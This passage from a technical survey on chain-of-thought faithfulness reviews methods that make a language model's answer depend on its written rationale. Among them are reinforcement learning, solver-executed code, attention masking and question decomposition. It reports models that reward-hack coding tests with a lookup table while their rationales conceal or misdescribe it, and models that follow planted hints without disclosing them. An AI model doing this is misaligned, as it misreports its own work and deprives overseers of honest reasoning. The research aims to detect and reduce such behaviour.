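| Model that writes only a rationale | No | 89.1 | 53.5 | 45.5 |
| Model that gives an answer and a rationale | No | 90.5 | 62.0 | 53.2 |

One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the rationale is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. A model given only the rationale and the options has to choose without knowing what was asked. The drop on e-SNLI is only one point, probably because its annotators were told to write self-contained explanations.

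The loss is much larger when a model writes the rationales, because a poor rationale leads to a wrong answer and the answering model can no longer use the question to correct it. The right answer was easier to recover from rationales written by the model that also gave an answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that a good rationale depends on the answer it explains. Such a rationale can be enough to recover the answer even if the model did not need it to reach that answer.

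### Training the model to answer without the question

Models can learn to write rationales that stand alone. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to do this by reinforcement learning. The model writes r from q, and the same network then has to predict the correct answer from r alone. The reward is

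ln p(a | r) − ln p₀(a | r₀)

where p₀ is a frozen copy of the original model and r₀ is a rationale that this copy wrote. A rationale therefore earns a reward if it makes the correct answer more predictable than the original model's rationale did. A penalty keeps the rationales close to what the original model would write, which discourages private codes. For comparison, they trained a second model in the same way but left the question in its input when it answered. Accuracy in per cent:

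| Task | Before training | Answers from r alone | Answers from q and r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Average | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

The average gap of 3.6 points comes from GSM8K and especially MMLU. This may be because MMLU's exam questions can be long, and the rationale had to fit everything the answer needed into at most 150 tokens. Training also changed the rationales on the addition task. The untrained model listed the numbers and gave a wrong total, while the trained one added them one at a time, as in 6 + 89 = 95, then 95 + 38 = 133.

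Viteri and colleagues then deleted or scrambled parts of the rationales. The model that answered from r alone lost 8.9 points more accuracy on average than the comparison model, and 25 points more on ARC-Challenge. The design nearly guarantees this, because the comparison model can still use the question when its rationale is damaged and the other model can't.

Deleting the question also stops hidden states from carrying information about it to the answer, because the network processes the words of the rationale afresh. But the rationale can still contain the answer. If the model can solve the cafeteria problem while it processes the question, it can write "The answer is 9" and get the full reward. Viteri and colleagues argue that this fails on hard problems, where the model has to work the answer out in writing. They also found that Llama's rationales became more useful to other models during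 training, even to the much older and smaller GPT-2. They take this as evidence against a private code, and it is good evidence, but a rationale that states its answer would be the most useful to other models. They claim only that the rationale is sufficient for the answer, and accept that the model could settle on the answer before writing the rationale.

### Letting a program compute the answer

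Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took the last step away from the language model altogether. Their model translates the question into a rationale that mixes English comments with code, and a deterministic solver runs the code. For a problem with 3 cars in a car park and 2 more arriving, the rationale breaks the question into subquestions and answers each with a line of Python, and the Python interpreter returns 5. Other tasks used a logic-programming language or a planner. The second factor is then

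p(a | q, r) = 1 if running r gives a, and 0 otherwise.

Phan and colleagues' fixed function has the same form but uses only the last line of the rationale. Here, every line the solver runs can affect the answer. The method still allows a program whose single line prints 9.

With OpenAI's Codex and greedy decoding, this method beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on nine of ten datasets. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 72.3% on GSM8K, from 59.9% to 81.6% on questions about dates, and from 48.5% to 58.9% on working out family relationships. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, it fell from 72.5% to 63.0%. Lyu and colleagues examined the StrategyQA questions that only the ordinary method got right and found that 29% of the failures were syntax errors in the code, which was in a language Codex had probably rarely seen in training.

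Much of the gain came from the solver calculating reliably. When the language model had to work out the answer itself after writing the same kind of code, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 50.8 points.

Lyu and colleagues guarantee only that the answer follows from the code, and say that the translation into code is still opaque. One of their example questions is whether a pear would sink in water. The model writes down the densities of pears and water, and the solver compares them. If a hint in the question led the model to write a density for the pear higher than water's, the answer that the pear sinks would still follow from the code, but the rationale would not show where the number came from.

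The guarantee doesn't cover the English comments either. The solver ignores them, and removing them made little difference to accuracy on three of the four datasets where Lyu and colleagues tried it. A reader who can't read code therefore relies on comments that play no role in the last step. The code can also be wrong and still give the right answer. When asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered yes, but it relied on the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

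*Logic-LM* (2023), which also passes a translated problem to a solver, describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition seems to concern correctness rather than faithfulness. If the translation is wrong, the answer is wrong, but it still came from the translation, and a reader can find the mistake by checking the code.

### Training and masking

For the many questions that don't translate into code, researchers have kept the question in the input and tried to make the answer depend more on the rationale. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) introduces FRODO, a method that uses two networks. One learns to write rationales and is rewarded for those that have a causal effect on the answer. The other learns to answer from the rationales, with altered ones as negative examples. The answering network still receives the question,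 so it could still bypass the rationale.

In *CASE*, Wang and colleagues train a single model and then block part of the shortcut when it answers. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes the training rationales. There are four training sets, shown here for the cafeteria problem:

| Training set | Question | Rationale | Answer | Tokens the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | Rationale and answer |
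| Altered rationale | Original | 23 − 20 = 4, 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 | Answer only |
| Misleading question | Original, plus a professor who believes the answer is 27 | 23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | Answer only |
| Empty question | None | 23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | Answer only |

Write r′ and a′ for the altered rationale and its answer, q* for the misleading question and ∅ for the empty one. The quantity that training makes small, averaged over the examples, is

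− log p(r | q) − log p(a | q, r) − log p(a′ | q, r′) − log p(a | q*, r) − log p(a | ∅, r)

The first two terms are ordinary fine-tuning on the factorisation. The third pairs the same question with a different rationale and answer, so a model that ignored r could not fit both answers. The fourth teaches the model to keep its answer when only the question changes, and the last teaches it to answer without the question. Because the last three terms cover only the answer tokens, the model doesn't learn to write false rationales.

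Wang and colleagues use an attention mask that sets the weights from answer tokens to question tokens to zero in every layer. The model still writes the rationale normally.

The experiments covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 500 questions each from ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. A faithfulness score between 0 and 1 combined four tests: replacing the rationale with dots, early answering, replacing the rationale with one that argues for another answer, and replacing the question while keeping the rationale. If the answer depends on the rationale, the first three should change it and the last should not. The full method had the highest score in all twelve combinations of model and task, on average 37% above the best competing method in each. Its accuracy averaged 74.88%, against 74.80% for the most accurate competitor in each combination.

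Training and masking contributed very different amounts. These are averages over the same twelve combinations:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.3 | 0.46 |
| Training only | 74.9 | 0.44 |
| Mask only | 69.4 | 0.65 |
| Both | 74.9 | 0.69 |

The training raised accuracy but slightly lowered the score, and nearly all of the gain in faithfulness came from the mask. Training did affect two of the four tests: answers generally followed altered rationales more often and altered questions less often. But a mask makes the tests easier to pass. With the question blocked and the rationale replaced by dots, the model has little but the options to answer from, so its answer is likely to change. The method also kept its advantage on question sets it had not trained on, which is less surprising because the mask applies to any question.

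FRODO did poorly in these tests, though they come from a paper proposing a rival method. On ARC-Challenge, it raised Llama 3.1's score from 0.30 to 0.57 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.33 to 0.19. On ARC-Easy, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 92.2% to 81.4%.

### What the mask leaves open

Even with the mask, information about the question can reach the answer through the hidden states of the rationale tokens, as described earlier. One of Wang and colleagues' results suggests that it does. When they masked the whole question on StrategyQA, replacing the question and keeping the words of the rationale still changed 65% of Llama's answers. Wang and colleagues explain that the model struggles to judge a statement it can't access. But if the model were only guessing between true and false, two guesses would differ at most half the time. Information about the new question was probably still reaching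 the answer, and the hidden states are the obvious route.

They also compared the mask with deleting the question after the model had written its rationale. Deletion satisfies their definition of faithfulness, p(a | q, r) = p(a | r), by construction. Yet it scored 0.37 on ARC-Easy, against 0.65 for the mask, and accuracy was 0.6 points lower. Replacing the question still changed 20% of the answers after deletion. A deleted question can't influence the answers, so those changes must come from something else, perhaps random sampling or altered answer options. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether the words of the rationale, which are all a reader has, screen off the question.

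The mask also has exceptions, because some answers legitimately depend on the question. For multiple-choice tasks it leaves the options visible, since a rationale may reach the right conclusion without giving the letter of the matching option. For true-or-false tasks it covers only 80% of the question tokens, so the model can still tell which statement to judge. Llama's accuracy on StrategyQA was 76.6% with this setting and 71.4% with the whole question masked.

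### Measuring reliance on the question

Jia and colleagues wanted measures of sufficiency, completeness and necessity that work for any task and don't need planted hints. They measured sufficiency by the uncertainty of the separate reference model mentioned earlier, and tried two approaches for completeness and necessity.

One uses attention masks to produce answer distributions without the question or without the rationale, and measures how far each is from the normal distribution:

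- Reliance on the question: KL(p(a | q, r) ‖ p(a | r)), which should be low.
- Reliance on the rationale: KL(p(a | q, r) ‖ p(a | q)), which should be high.

The other uses gradients to measure how strongly a tiny change in each token's vector would affect the probability of the answer. The share of this sensitivity that falls on question tokens measures reliance on the question, and likewise for the rationale. A gradient adds up the effects along every path through the network, including the path through the rationale's hidden states, which the mask leaves in place.

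To check the measures, Jia and colleagues gave science questions from GPQA, with hints added, to Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They kept the cases where the hint changed the answer, and four frontier models judged whether each rationale acknowledged the hint's influence. The judges found that 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's rationales did, compared with 54.3% of the distilled model's. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The masked measure of reliance on the rationale incorrectly rated the distilled model as more faithful, by a statistically significant margin.

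With only two models to rank, an uninformative measure would get the order right half the time, so passing this check is only weak evidence that a measure is good, though failing it can reveal a bad one.

Jia and colleagues also found that the masked measure of reliance on the question behaves erratically when the model is nearly certain of its answer. For example, if masking the question swaps the probabilities of two answers, the divergence is about 1.8 nats when the model had given its original answer a probability of 0.9, and about 6.9 nats when it had given 0.999, although the answer flips in both cases. Reinforcement learning tends to produce very confident models, so Jia and colleagues used the gradient measures as their main ones.

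### Changing what reinforcement learning reinforces

Jia and colleagues then changed how a model learns from its own outputs. Their four methods keep the sampling and the rewards of GRPO and alter only the update of the parameters:

- *Update mask*: block attention from the answer to the question while computing the update.
- *Gradient mask*: compute everything normally, but stop the learning signal from passing along those same connections.
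- *CoT Gradient*: let only the rationale's token positions contribute to the change in the parameters.
- *FACT*: disturb the internal representation of the question in the direction that hurts most, and train the model to cope.

All of this happens in training, unlike the masking in CASE. The trained model still sees the whole question when it answers, so it doesn't have to use the rationale.

In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model learned arithmetic from questions that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom included them in its rationales. All four methods made rationales include the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model substantially more accurate when the guess was wrong. Jia and colleagues then changed the guess in either the question or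 the rationale. Ordinary training made the answer increasingly more sensitive to the guess in the question than to the one in the rationale. With either of the two masks or CoT Gradient, the answer was about equally sensitive to both or more sensitive to the guess in the rationale.

However, the count of mentions can be too high because it includes any rationale that contains the guessed number. A model that follows the guess gives that number as its answer, so a rationale that only states its own answer would count as a mention.

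The same issue arises in the second experiment, on repairing faulty programs. The reward depended on tests that the model could read in the question, and all the models learned to cheat with a lookup table that returned the expected output for each test. They passed nearly every visible test but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The rationales almost never revealed the lookup table after ordinary training or the gradient mask, but did so far more often after the other three methods. However, the main measure counted a rationale as revealing the cheat if it contained the lookup code. In the example that Jia and colleagues print, all three improved rationales describe ordinary bugs in prose and then present the lookup table as the corrected version. The rationale now includes code that a user could already read in the answer. A language model that judged whether the rationales revealed the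 strategy gave similar results, with CoT Gradient the most consistent.

The third experiment is the most persuasive because the training questions contained no hints. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on competition mathematics and tested on questions with wrong hints. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training on accuracy without hints, and the two models followed wrong hints about equally often. Among the answers that followed a hint, the rationales disclosed it less and less as ordinary training went on, while explicit acknowledgements held steady with CoT Gradient. The two masking methods needed too much compute to run at this scale, because the amount grows with the square of the length of the text.

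### Keeping a hint out of the reasoning

Even if the rationale perfectly screens off the answer from the hint, the hint can still change the answer by changing the rationale. In the invented figures used earlier, blocking the shortcut from hint to answer would lower the probability of the hinted answer only from 0.90 to 0.80.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, narrowed this route by splitting up the writing of the rationale. In *factored decomposition*, the model first breaks the question into subquestions. It then answers each one in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestions, though a later subquestion may include an earlier answer. To find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it asks separately when each band formed and gets 1996 and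 2004. Finally, it answers the original question with the list of subquestions and subanswers in its input. If s₁ and s₂ are independent subquestions and b₁ and b₂ their answers, then

p(r | q) = p(s₁, s₂ | q) · p(b₁ | s₁) · p(b₂ | s₂)

A hint in q can affect which subquestions the model asks, but it can affect the subanswers only through their wording.

For comparison, the model also wrote either an ordinary rationale or subquestions and answers in one continuous text (*chain-of-thought decomposition*). The experiments used 1,200 questions from four sets and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

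| Measure | Ordinary rationale | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the rationale short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

Solved examples without reasoning scored 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the benefit of an ordinary rationale, but a wrong suggestion did less than half as much damage. Chain-of-thought decomposition had mixed results. Its answers depended more on the text of the rationale than ordinary answers did, yet they were the most easily swayed by the user. One would expect both results if a slanted rationale can control the answer.

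The last prompt of factored decomposition still contains the original question, including the suggestion, so the remaining 9.2 points could come from the choice of subquestions or from a shortcut at the final step. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not separate the two. Removing the question from that prompt would prevent the shortcut, but the subquestions and their answers would then have to contain everything needed for the final answer. The model had trouble with a milder version of this requirement, sometimes writing subquestions that made no sense without the original question and asking them again after failing to get an answer.
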